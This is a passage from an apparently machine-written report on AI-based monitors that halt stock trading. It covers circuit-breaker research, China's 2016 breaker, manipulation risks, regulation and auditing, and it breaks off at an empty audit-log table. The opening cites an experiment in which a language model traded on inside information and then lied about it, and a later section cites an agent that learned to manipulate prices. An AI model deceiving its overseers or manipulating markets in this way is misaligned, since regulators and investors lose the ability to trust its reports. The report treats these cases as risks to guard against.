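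The systems' responses might not match what they do in a real crash. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that firms' AI can optimise against regulatory requirements. They cite an experiment in which a language model, told to obey securities law and maximise profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it. A trading system could report that it would hold its shares in a crash, but sell them when one happens.

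Even an honest response may be a poor forecast of the firm's trades. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people may be unable to understand or reliably anticipate how AI agents will act. In the ECB experiment, copies of one model gave different answers to the same prompt, so authorities would have to repeat each query many times. They would also have to compare the responses with the firm's actual trades later.

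The links could also make authorities and firms depend on the same AI vendors. Danielsson and Uthemann expect most firms and authorities to buy their AI from a handful of vendors, and think central banks will probably have to outsource. The authority's system could then make the same mistakes as the systems it queries.

Federated learning could let authorities build a common monitor without seeing institutions' confidential data. Each institution trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, which authorities could then combine into a common model. But a monitor built from traders' models might have the same blind spots as those models, and every authority that used it would share them.

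For these reasons, the links are better suited to testing a monitor in advance than to deciding when to halt trading. A link that failed or was hacked during a crash could mislead every authority connected to it. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal for an AI registry carries less risk. Firms would record which AI systems they use in critical functions, and authorities would track the vendors and training data behind them. An exchange with access to these records could avoid choosing a monitor based on the model most of its traders already use.

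### Keeping a plain price rule as a backstop

A published price rule is a useful backstop because it does not use news, so a convincing false report cannot prevent it from halting trading during a fall. The monitor should be able to add a halt but never cancel one that the price rule requires.

If the agents and the monitor err together in 2.6% of situations, and the price rule misses 30% of the resulting falls, trading continues through a harmful fall in about 0.8% of situations. This assumes the rule has the same miss rate when the AI systems fail as at other times, which may be too optimistic. The US price bands, for example, never paused trading during the gradual fall in the fake-headline simulation. A second threshold like London's would catch some of the falls that these bands miss.

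The backstop reduces missed events but cannot prevent false halts, because the monitor can still halt trading on its own, so corrupted data needs a separate safeguard. If the two independent price feeds differ by more than a set amount, the exchange could suspend the monitor's power to halt trading and alert its staff. The price rule would stay in force, using the feed that matches the exchange's own record of trades.

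## Preparing for traders who anticipate or provoke the halt

A published price rule is hard to fool, but traders can see how close the market is to a halt, and some will sell before it happens. Traders can't see the threshold of a learned trigger. Whether that helps depends on how they respond to a halt they fear but cannot predict exactly.

### One seller's choice

Suppose a fund plans to sell its shares in a company gradually over an afternoon. The price is $95, and the exchange will stop trading in the stock for the rest of the day if it falls to $93. If the halt catches the fund, it has to keep its shares overnight, at an expected cost of $3 a share from possible bad news and the lack of cash. Selling everything now costs $0.60 a share, because a hurried sale gets a worse price. If p is the probability that the halt comes before the fund has finished, it should sell now when

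p × $3 > $0.60

or when p is above 20%.

The sale lowers the price, which raises p for everyone else who owns the stock. Some of them then sell for the same reason. This feedback, called the magnet effect, may push the price to $93 when it would otherwise have stayed higher.

The same calculation shows when the effect should be weak. If the halt lasted two minutes and being caught in it cost $0.30 a share, selling early would be a mistake even if the halt were certain.

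The idea goes back to a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. As Jian, Zhu and colleagues summarise it in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, traders who need to sell spread their sales over time if there is no circuit breaker, but bring them forward when a breaker is about to fire. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites research on the Tehran exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did.

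### Why a halt can lower prices before it happens

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) built a fuller model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In it, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a stock's dividend will grow, and the optimists borrow money to hold more of the stock. Nobody has inside information and the market has no other flaws, so any harm comes from the halt itself.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If the optimists value the stock at $100, the pessimists value it at $90 and the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the price is $99. (These numbers are invented, and the real model lets the valuations change.)

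Now suppose the market closes after a fall of a certain size. Investors who have borrowed can't sell while it is closed, so they might be unable to repay their loans if bad news arrives. The optimists therefore have to stop borrowing by the time of the halt. The price then has to be one the pessimists will accept, however small their share of the wealth, so it drops to $90.

The optimists expect this and cut their borrowing as the price approaches the threshold, which pushes the price down further. The breaker makes the price more likely to fall to the threshold than it would be without one. The difference is negligible while the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price gets closer. It disappears at the very end, when the price would almost certainly reach the threshold anyway.

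Oddly, the breaker adds more volatility when there are few pessimists. If pessimists owned half the wealth, the price without a breaker would be $95 and would have only $5 to fall instead of $9.

In the model, a tight breaker also reduces the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest prices and makes very large gaps rarer, which could spare some borrowers from having to sell during the day. But medium-sized gaps become more common, and typical volatility can rise considerably.

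### The evidence from E-Mini futures

The published version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), also tests the model on market data. Market-wide halts are too rare to study directly, so the researchers measured the "distance to circuit breaker", or how far the market is from the nearest threshold. If the S&P 500 is down 4% and the first threshold is 7%, the distance is three percentage points.

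Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, describes results based on transactions in E-Mini S&P 500 futures from 2013, when the current US rule took effect, to 2020. As the market approached the threshold for a halt, volatility and abnormal trading volume rose, and returns became more negatively skewed, so sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market came.

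These patterns fit the model, but they don't show how many halts the magnet effect has caused. Markets usually become more volatile when they fall, with or without a circuit breaker. The acceleration near the threshold is better evidence, but much of it probably comes from a few days in March 2020, because the S&P 500 has rarely come close to a 7% fall.

Chen, who has studied how halts go wrong, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared its threshold in March 2020, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. He thinks a circuit breaker based only on price is probably a bad idea and that regulators should look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading, which is an argument for a better monitor.

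### When a tight breaker encourages a run

Traders may also sell early because they fear others will sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models investors who may all suddenly need cash, either now or later. A market maker buys whatever they sell, but at a lower price after each sale, and nobody knows whose order will go first. Some investors who don't need cash yet sell anyway to get ahead of the others. If the cash shortage never comes, their sales have pushed the price down unnecessarily.

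Ideally, a circuit breaker would block only these early sales. But the exchange can't tell them apart from sales by investors who need cash now, so the best threshold depends on which kind is more likely:

- If investors probably need cash now, the breaker should be loose, so that they can trade.
- If a later shortage is fairly likely, the breaker should be tight, because many of the sales are premature.
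- If a later shortage is possible but unlikely, a tight breaker can cause the run it was meant to prevent.

In the last case, a tight breaker can encourage investors to sell early because it limits their loss if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose it closes the market after a 2% fall. An investor who sells out of fear and is mistaken loses about 2% at most. Without the breaker, a crowd of early sellers might push the price down by 8%, and the risk of selling at that price would discourage many of them from selling at all.

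Bongaerts and colleagues propose a forward-looking breaker that is strictest when a run would do the most harm, and illustrate how to estimate the necessary probabilities from market data. A learned monitor could supply these estimates, but it would have to be fairly accurate. If it rated a small risk of a shortage as moderate, the breaker would tighten in the one case where tightening backfires.

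The effect of a halt also depends on the quality of traders' information. Magnani and Munro (2020), in *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, ran a laboratory market in which investors feared a future cash shortage and received news about it over time. They found that circuit breakers could leave investors better off when the news was of high quality, but could have perverse effects on trading when it was of low quality. A monitor that halts trading without explanation may therefore do worse than one that publishes the reason for its alarm.

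### China's four-day circuit breaker

The best-known apparent case of the magnet effect comes from China. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% between June and August 2015. In response, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

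The breaker fired on the first trading day of the year and again three days later. Jian and colleagues give the times.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading pauses | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading time between the two halts | Less than 7 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |

On 7 January the market was open for only 14 minutes, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016), republished from Quartz. The CSRC suspended the breaker that evening. According to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, the regulator explained that the breaker had amplified volatility instead of calming the market.

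The design gave sellers a strong reason to hurry because, when trading resumed after the first halt, the index was only about two percentage points away from a closure that would stop them from selling until the next day. The gap in the United States is 13 points, from the first halt at 7% to the closure at 20%. Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, in *Circuit Breakers*, surveyed 44 trading venues later in 2016, and none of the stock markets that reported more than one market-wide threshold had a gap of less than three points. Chinese share prices are also more volatile than American ones, so Chen argues that China needed wider thresholds than the US.

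Even so, two bad days don't prove that the breaker caused the falls. Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second data on CSI 300 futures. As the index approached a threshold, further falls did not become more likely and ordinary volatility barely changed. Sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely. Demand for immediate trades rose, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly.

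They then examined a period without the breaker in which the index had moved far enough to have triggered it, and found that the distance to the threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This comparison makes the breaker a more likely cause, though the evidence still comes from four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the halts delayed price discovery, but it studies the same two crashes, so it provides little independent confirmation.

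Hong Kong's market, which the breaker did not cover, also fell 7% in the first week of January. So some of the mainland's fall might have happened without the breaker, unless Hong Kong was reacting to the panic there.

### Halts that traders do not fear

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found no magnet effect in 3,271 automatic interruptions on two European exchanges. Trading became less aggressive and less volatile as the price approached the threshold. Falling prices even tended to turn back.

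The halts in this sample were short. *Managing Excess Volatility*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, covers the same number of interruptions and reports that they lasted a little over two minutes on Xetra, the German trading platform, and a little over five in Madrid. During each halt, the exchange ran an auction and showed traders the likely price. A seller caught in such a halt can trade again within minutes, so they have little reason to sell early at a worse price. In China, by contrast, the second halt lasted until the next day.

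This difference may also explain why researchers give conflicting advice about thresholds. Clapham and colleagues found that narrower price ranges and shorter interruptions reduced volatility more, while Chen warns that tight thresholds backfire. A tight threshold is probably much safer when the halt is short.

Older research is just as divided. Jian and colleagues list three studies that found no magnet effect and four that did. Some of the positive results may be misleading, because heavy trading just before a halt can itself move the price to its limit. On Xetra and in Madrid, the number of trades jumped in the last seconds before an interruption, although Clapham found that trading slowed as the price approached the threshold.

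### What secrecy achieves

If traders can't see the threshold, they have no obvious level to race towards. Xetra and Madrid provide a partial test, because both set their limits stock by stock but only Madrid published them.

Clapham and colleagues estimated Xetra's secret limits from public trade data. For each stock, they looked for the largest move away from the last auction price shortly before an interruption. When they checked the method on Madrid, which publishes its limits, more than 81% of the estimates were within a quarter of a percentage point of the published figure. About two-thirds of the estimates for Xetra were between 2.9% and 3%.

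Disclosing the limits made no difference to how well the interruptions worked, possibly because undisclosed limits were easy to work out. Clapham also found no magnet effect with either type of limit. So there is little evidence that secrecy helps when halts are short, and no comparable test for long ones.

A trained model is harder to reconstruct than a single percentage, since it depends on many signals and changes whenever its developers retrain it. But every halt is public, and trading firms can buy most of the same market data, so they could train their own models to predict the monitor's alarms. The invented exchange, with 500 stocks and about 5,000 halts a year, would give them plenty of examples. Their models would not need to be exact, because the fund in the first example only has to know whether the probability of a halt is above 20%.

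### Two funds and a hidden trigger

Uncertainty about the threshold can also make traders leave earlier. Suppose there is a second fund alongside the first, and it would lose only $2 a share if it were trapped. Selling early costs it $0.60 a share too, so it waits until the probability of a halt reaches 30%. At any price, both funds expect a further fall of between $0 and $2 in the next few minutes, with every amount equally likely. Each fund's sale lowers the price by $0.40.

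The public trigger is at $93. When the trigger is hidden, the funds think it is equally likely to be at $92, $93 or $94.

| Current price | Probability of a halt, public trigger | Probability of a halt, hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $95.00 | 0% | 17% |
| $94.90 | 5% | 20% |
| $94.60 | 20% | 30% |
| $94.40 | 30% | 37% |
| $94.20 | 40% | 43% |

With the public trigger, the first fund sells at $94.60. Its sale lowers the price to $94.20, at which the second fund also sells. The second sale lowers the price to $93.80 and raises the probability of a halt to 60%, three times what it was before either fund sold.

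With the hidden trigger, the first fund sells at $94.90, and the second follows at $94.50. Each sells 30 cents higher than under the public rule, even though the trigger price they expect on average is the same.

However, the hidden trigger can weaken the final rush. If the price slips to $93.80 and trading continues, the funds know the trigger was not at $94. They would then put the probability of a halt at 35%, compared with 60% under the public rule. If they instead thought the monitor would fire at $91, $92 or $93, they would sell later than under the public rule. An exchange that has recently had several false halts should expect traders to assume the monitor will fire at a higher price.

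The example leaves out one danger of a learned trigger that uses order-book data. A market maker who cancels buy orders for fear of a halt may raise the alarm score directly, before any shares have traded. Other firms that are estimating the score would see it rise and cancel their orders too. Under a price rule, these cancellations would bring the halt closer only if they moved the price.

The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a halt triggered by volatility produces a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by the price level, and presents this as a first step towards a better design. An exchange could publish a volatility trigger in full, so this result supports changing what the rule measures more than it supports keeping the rule secret.

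### Why past data become a poor guide

A monitor is trained on market data from before it existed, but traders change their behavior once it can halt trading. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who applied it to economic policy in the 1970s.

Suppose that before the monitor's launch, a stock loses 40% of its waiting buy orders on 20 days a year, and a crash follows on two of them. The monitor learns to treat such a loss as a 10% chance of a crash. After the launch, market makers start withdrawing as soon as the order book begins to thin, to avoid being caught in a halt. The stock now loses 40% of its buy orders on 50 days a year, still with two crashes, so the true probability is 4%. If the monitor halts trading every time, it causes 48 false halts a year, compared with 18 at the earlier rate.

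Traders can also make a signal disappear. A large seller who wants to finish before a halt has reason to avoid whatever seems to trigger the monitor, so the next crash may begin without the usual warning.

Simple price rules have a version of this problem. Chen and colleagues warn that data from before a circuit breaker existed can severely underestimate how often it will fire, which may lead regulators to choose too tight a threshold. Past halts also distort the data in another way. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, study halts in E-Mini futures that fire immediately after economic announcements. They show that the trigger rules make standard estimates of the news's effect on the price unreliable, and more data does not fix this. Developers who use such estimates to label past falls as justified or excessive would pass the error on to the monitor. (Retraining on halted markets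 adds the problem of missing outcomes.)

Shadow mode can't reveal any of this, so an exchange could choose half of its stocks at random, publish the list and let the monitor halt only those, while still calculating the score for every stock. If selling speeds up as the score rises in the stocks that can be halted but not in the others, traders are probably anticipating the halt. The comparison would be imperfect, since traders who fear a halt in one stock may sell another.

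### People who want a halt, and people who don't

Some traders may try to cause a halt because they hold positions that gain from it. Others may try to prevent one, for example because they still have shares to sell. In the 2016 survey by Clapham and colleagues, 92% of exchanges published full information about their thresholds, but three withheld some of it because they worried that traders would set off interruptions on purpose. Two of the three mentioned market manipulation.

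A hidden trigger is harder to set off deliberately than a published price threshold, but a monitor that reads many signals gives manipulators more inputs to influence. Secrecy also creates a risk of leaks, which a published price rule avoids. Anyone who can see the live score, such as an employee of the exchange or of its software supplier, could trade ahead of a halt.

A trader may manipulate the market without intending to. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an AI agent by trial and error in a simulated market. The agent had to start and finish with no shares, so any reliable profit had to come from its own effect on the price, not from holding an asset that happened to rise.

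The agent found profitable manipulative strategies when volatility was moderate, even with little training data and no knowledge of how prices in the simulation worked. It did better than a conventional method that had the correct price formula but had to estimate its parameters. When volatility was high, neither method succeeded, and when it was low, the conventional method did better. The researchers also cite earlier work by Mizuta, in which an algorithm arrived at a manipulative strategy in an artificial market.

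These results show that an agent can learn manipulation from the pursuit of profit alone, but not how often this would happen in practice. The researchers built a market in which they knew manipulation could be profitable, and used a formula in place of other traders. The simulation also had no trading halts, so we can only guess whether an agent would learn to provoke or prevent one. An exchange could test this by letting learning agents trade against its monitor in a closed simulation. It should treat any weakness they find like a security flaw and fix it before telling anyone outside the exchange.

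### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Selling ahead of a halt | Causing a halt | Preventing a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short first halt | Removes most of the reason | Usually reduces the profit | No effect |
| Random timing | Little help, and may add to fear | Makes the halt harder to exploit | Little effect |
| Delayed disclosure of scores | Some help until firms learn to estimate them | Some help | Some help |
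| Surveillance of who gains | No effect | Deters repeated attempts | Works only if it covers near misses |
| Fixed price rule as a backstop | Has its own magnet effect | No effect | Limits the damage |

Exchanges already use random timing, mostly at the end of a halt. In the 2016 survey, 11 of 17 auction-type interruptions ended at a random moment. Deutsche Börse's *Protective Mechanisms* describes the same practice on Xetra, where the auction generally ends at random after a minimum time. Nobody can then be sure of placing an order in the last instant before the restart. Randomising the start of a halt is riskier, because a random delay of up to 30 seconds would average 15 seconds, which is too long in a crash as fast as the one in 2010. The exchange could instead vary the alarm threshold slightly, which adds no delay but still makes traders less certain when to get out.

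Delayed disclosure means publishing the monitor's scores after, say, a month. Outsiders could then check its record without getting a live signal to trade on. But the scores are excellent training data for anyone who wants to copy the monitor, so a delay helps most if the developers have changed the model in the meantime. The exchange can still explain its method immediately. *Information pursuant to Section 24 (2b) of the Stock Exchange Act*, from the German exchange Tradegate BSX, does this for a simpler trigger. It describes the circumstances that lead to an interruption and the principles for setting the technical limits.

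Surveillance can show after the fact which accounts repeatedly gained from halts, including through related securities, but investigators have to allow for luck. Suppose 200 firms each have a 50% chance of gaining from any given halt. Over 20 halts, about one of them would gain at least 16 times by chance. Some firms would also gain that often for innocent reasons, such as a long-standing bet that prices will fall. Repeated gains therefore justify an investigation but don't prove abuse. To catch traders who keep the monitor from triggering a halt, investigators also have to examine price falls in which the score stayed just below the threshold.

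The fixed price rule limits what a manipulator can achieve by preventing the monitor from triggering a halt, because the rule depends only on price. But traders can still push the price towards the rule's threshold by rushing to trade before a halt, as they did in China. The exchange can reduce that risk by setting the threshold well outside the stock's normal daily movements, keeping the first halt short and setting a much more distant threshold for any halt that lasts until the next day.

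## Deciding who may halt the market and who audits the monitor

A monitor that can stop trading gives its owner power over everyone in the market. The exchange is the obvious owner because it already runs the halts, but a trading firm, a software vendor or a public authority could also operate the monitor. These parties see different data and have different reasons to stop trading or let it continue.

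### Four possible owners

| Owner | Data it holds | Interest in halting | Who answers for a wrong halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Every order on its own market and the member that sent it | Loses fees during a halt, but a crash hurts its reputation | The exchange, to its regulator |
| Trading firm | Its own positions and plans | May profit from a halt, or may still have shares to sell | The firm, if it stops only its own trading |
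| Outside vendor | Whatever its clients supply, perhaps from several markets | Wants to keep its clients, who may include traders | Usually the client, who may have a claim under the contract |
| Public authority | Reports from many firms and markets, often late | Expects more blame for a crash than for a needless halt | The authority, to parliament or the courts |

A trading firm is the easiest candidate to rule out for the power to halt the market, because it may hold positions that gain from the halt. It is the natural owner of a kill switch for its own agents, but it should not be able to stop its competitors from trading.

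The other owners might use the same model and still halt at different times because they weigh missed crashes and false halts differently. Under the earlier cost rule, trading should stop at a crash probability of about 2% if a missed crash costs investors as a whole 50 times as much as a false halt. An exchange that counts only its own fees and reputation might put that ratio at 10 and wait until the probability reaches 9%. Officials who fear losing their jobs after a crash might put the ratio at 200 and halt at 0.5%.

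One remedy is to split the work between the exchange and the regulator. The exchange runs the model because it has the fastest data, and the regulator approves the cost estimates and the threshold in advance. Neither can then change the threshold alone during market stress.

Public authorities are poorly placed to run the model themselves because they are often not allowed to share data. Danielsson and Uthemann (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025) add that most of the authorities' crisis tools depend on human decisions, and sometimes on committee meetings. They want authorities to automate some of these tools, such as emergency lending, but do not propose an automatic trading halt.

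### Settling responsibility in advance

After a wrong halt, the exchange can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the data, and the managers can say that nobody understands the model. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this problem wherever finance uses AI. They write that when an AI decision disrupts a market, it may be impossible to tell whether the institution, the vendor, an executive or the developers were responsible, because the systems are proprietary and leave few traces of how they reached a decision. Enforcement might then punish the wrong party or encourage firms to be less open.

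In its February briefing on algorithmic trading, ESMA (2026) explains that a trading firm that buys or outsources an algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with EU rules. The firm's contract with the provider should let it monitor, suspend or terminate the algorithm without the provider's consent. An exchange that rents a monitor could adopt the same terms.

It may struggle to get them. The Bank of England and the FCA run an AI Consortium of people from finance, technology and academia. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members saying at the February meeting that vendors often change their products at short notice and that firms have limited control over the changes. An exchange has more control over a small model it runs on its own machines, such as a random forest trained on order-book data, because nobody outside can update it.

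Holding an exchange accountable to its regulator does not compensate investors who could not sell during a halt. US courts have generally protected exchanges from private lawsuits over their regulatory decisions. An exchange could promise to compensate investors for false halts, but it would then have a financial reason not to admit that a halt was false.

### What a person can do in time

The most cautious design requires an official to approve every halt. In March 2020, CME's staff needed about a minute to stop futures trading by hand, and they only had to copy a decision that the stock exchanges had already made. An official who also has to judge whether the alarm is right will probably take longer.

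Alarms can also arrive too fast for people to review. The invented exchange from the section on thresholds has about 5,000 halts a year, or 20 a day, which a small team could handle if they were evenly spaced. But if 200 arrive in one turbulent hour, the team has to decide on one every 18 seconds.

Human review could still improve the halts considerably. Suppose officials reject 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly reject 10% of the correct ones. The 4,900 false halts would fall to 980 and the 180 correct ones to 162, raising the share of justified halts from under 4% to 14%. However, every real crash would continue while an official reviewed the alarm.

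Breeden's doubts about keeping a human in the loop concern agents that trade or make payments. These agents act far more often than a market halts, so her doubts do not rule out human approval for halts. She concludes that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. In February, the consortium's members discussed how agentic AI might leave so little time for decisions that it strains kill switches and circuit breakers. Some asked whether AI-driven markets posed any new risks compared with ordinary algorithmic trading, and others answered that AI is less predictable and operates at a larger scale. The minutes record members' views and do not indicate future policy.

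A halt also gives people time to think, so the exchange can halt trading first and review the decision afterwards. The monitor might stop a stock for two minutes on its own authority, and trading would then resume unless a named official extended the halt. In the invented example, each of the 500 stocks would lose about 20 minutes of trading a year to the 4,900 false halts if officials extended none of them. A short first halt also gives traders less reason to sell before it happens.

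The case for requiring human approval grows stronger as a halt covers more of the market. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB asks firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. For a monitor, this could mean allowing a short pause in one stock without approval but requiring an official's agreement to halt a hundred. The published price rule would remain in force while the official decides.

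Ordinary software should enforce these limits. At the consortium's June meeting, the co-chairs raised the idea of "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's uncertain reasoning from the fixed actions that follow. The technology for such guardrails is increasingly well established, according to the meeting's minutes (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). In a halt system, the model would send only a score. A short program that anyone at the exchange can read would compare the score with the threshold, count the stocks already halted and end the pause after two minutes.

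The exchange must also decide which halts its staff may cancel. For trading firms, ESMA distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. A trader can't override a hard block without a thorough review of the limit. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss, preferably by typing something rather than clicking. A halt under the published price rule should work like a hard block, while a halt from the learned trigger can work like a soft one, with the official entering a reason for lifting it.

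### Where present rules stop

Most of the detailed rules cover algorithms that trade. A monitor that halts the market sends no orders, so many of those rules do not apply to it.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Does it reach an exchange's monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6 | Firms that trade with algorithms | No |
| MiFID II Article 48 and RTS 7 | EU trading venues | Yes, as part of the halt mechanism |
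| Regulation SCI | US exchanges and other core market systems | Yes, mainly for reliability and security |
| LULD Plan | US exchanges, for the shared price bands | Only if the model changes the bands |
| Model-risk guidance for banks | Banks | No |
| FSB sound practices | Financial institutions that choose to use them | Yes, but voluntarily |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in the EU | Probably, but with few duties |

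MiFID II is the EU's main law on securities trading. ESMA reads its definition of algorithmic trading as covering any algorithm that determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The definition excludes software that only informs a trader and, by the same reasoning, software that only signals an exchange to halt trading.

A trading firm's monitor, by contrast, falls within the rules if it cancels or changes the firm's orders, because it then helps determine how the firm manages them. ESMA also lists changes to kill-switch logic and alert triggers among those after which a firm should consider retesting. A broker's freeze on its customers' agents could therefore face closer checks than a model that halts the whole market.

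Article 48 requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading after a significant price move in a short period. They must calibrate the parameters of their halts to the market and report those parameters, and any material changes to them, to the national regulator. The original 2017 version of RTS 7, the technical standard for venues, requires exchanges to test halt mechanisms before use and periodically afterwards, to record changes, and to have a procedure for manual overrides.

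These duties suit a price limit, which is a single number. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and reporting all of them would hardly help the regulator predict when trading will stop. A more useful report on a learned trigger would include the threshold, the expected number of false halts and the test results.

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires US exchanges to keep their systems reliable and secure, report serious failures and review the systems every year. These checks mostly concern whether a system works as intended, so they could miss a monitor that runs reliably but halts the wrong stocks.

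The exchanges can amend the LULD Plan only with the SEC's approval. If the plan used a learned trigger, it would be unclear whether changing the model's weights counted as an amendment. If it did, the exchanges would need approval for every retraining; otherwise, they could change when trading stops without any public process.

US and UK banking regulators' guidance on model risk addresses the model's judgement more directly, but it was written for banks and fits new AI imperfectly. Members of the consortium said that UK banks often classify generative AI as high risk under this guidance, which can make it hard to match the controls to the use. An exchange could still adopt the basic practice of having a model tested by people who did not build it.

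### ESMA's briefing as a template

ESMA's non-binding briefing followed a review of trading firms' controls after the Nordic flash crash of 2022. ESMA wrote it for those firms and their supervisors, but an exchange could apply much of it to a monitor.

Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and must timestamp, approve and record the change. ESMA says that retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed or using an algorithm in a new market may require a new test. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a monitor is retrained every month and each version causes 5% more false halts than the last, no single version looks alarming, but after a year the number of false halts has risen by 80%.

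Firms must also assess their own compliance every year. ESMA expects them to go through the rules article by article and give reasons for each conclusion. The risk management function leads the assessment, internal auditors review it where the firm has them, and senior management approves it. All these people work for the owner of the algorithm, which is a weakness if the algorithm can stop other people's trading. Supervisors should check how the assessment treats AI.

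The briefing examines one firm at a time. Breeden argues that the question has broadened from whether firms can use models well to whether the financial system can also observe and contain what the models do. An exchange's monitor is one way to do this, but ESMA's guidance covers the monitor in less detail than the models it watches.

### The AI Act and the FSB's sound practices

The EU AI Act probably covers a monitor based on a trained model but would impose few duties. The Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. ESMA says AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside that category, although the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* lists the high-risk uses in finance as assessing creditworthiness, credit scoring, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health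 insurance, none of which resembles what a halt monitor does.

The high-risk list also includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which appears to mean services such as data centres and internet exchange points, not stock exchanges. The Act's transparency duties apply to some systems that interact directly with people, so they would not cover a monitor that only sends halt messages to other machines. Neither ESMA nor CMS discusses an exchange's monitor, so a regulator could reach a different view.

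Supervision is changing faster than these duties. In July 2026, according to a list kept by ICMA, a capital markets trade body, Germany's financial regulator BaFin took on market surveillance of AI systems directly related to regulated financial activities. In May, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in the firms its members regulate.

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, covers more of a monitor's life cycle than the other texts. Its first four practices concern governance across the institution, including the board's role and clear accountability. The next six follow an AI system from the first risk assessment through the choice of model, data, explainability and performance to human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risks and outside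 suppliers. Institutions should apply the practices more strictly where the AI is more important or riskier, so a model that can halt a market would need some of the strictest treatment.

The practices are voluntary. The FSB (2026) said when it announced the consultation that it did not intend to create an international standard or prescribe an approach. GFMA (2026), a trade body for global financial markets, argued in its response that regulators should not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. This argument is reasonable for the choice of model, where a detailed rule would soon be out of date, but less persuasive for record-keeping, because investors who can't trade during a halt never agreed to rely on the exchange's voluntary practices.

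### How to audit the monitor

An audit starts with an inventory, which should list every version of the model, the dates each was in use, the training data, the live data feeds, the thresholds, the suppliers and the people who can see or change the score. *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, likewise translates the FSB's practice on risk management into inventories, approvals and documents covering a system's whole life.

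The auditors then compare this inventory with what the traders use. In February, consortium members pointed out that failures can be correlated even where the models differ, because firms share other dependencies. To check that the monitor is independent, the auditors should therefore also look for shared cloud providers, news services and data vendors. Replacing these may be difficult. A survey that consortium members conducted within their own network suggested that buyers have few alternative suppliers of models and computing power.

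The auditors should also be independent of the exchange, and must not have built the monitor or advised the firms it tracks. If the exchange pays them, the regulator could choose them, so that auditors don't win more work by being lenient.

The auditors next replay every halt and near miss. A near miss can be a score that reached at least half the threshold, a halt that an official cut short, or a large fall that triggered no alarm. The auditors run the stored data through the version of the model in use at the time and check that it produces the same score. Some language models can give different answers to the same input, so the log must also contain the model's original answer.

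Auditing the monitor requires records made at the time of each decision. The exchange should store the data as the monitor received them, when they arrived, the model version, the score, the threshold, any news text and what people did next. An exchange that scores 500 stocks once a minute makes 195,000 decisions in a trading day. At 10 kilobytes each, the records would take up about 2 gigabytes a day, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

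Staff should practise the manual override in drills where they impose a halt, lift one and switch the monitor off. Some drills should be unannounced, and some should be run with the monitor's screen disabled. The auditors time each step and look for side effects. Some consortium members worried that using a kill switch to shut down a system might also block payments across the financial system. Similarly, switching off an exchange's monitor could cut off data that the exchange's price bands depend on.

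The auditors also check who approved each change. The exchange should test a supplier's update before it goes live, and each new version should get the same test as the original, so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's final report as saying that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts. So if a language model reads the news for the monitor, a new instruction to that model needs approval too, even if the model isn't retrained.

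Finally, the exchange publishes the results. A monthly report could give the number of halts, how many the auditors judged false, the near misses, the overrides and the changes to the model. The exchange can delay publishing details that would help traders copy the monitor. Consortium members suggested in June that more standardised reports of AI incidents would help firms learn from one another's failures, and such reports could help exchanges too.

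### Auditing one false halt

In this invented case, the monitor halts trading in a company called Calder Pumps. It halts a stock for two minutes when the probability of a crash is above 2%, and an official can extend the halt to ten minutes. The auditors start with the log.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
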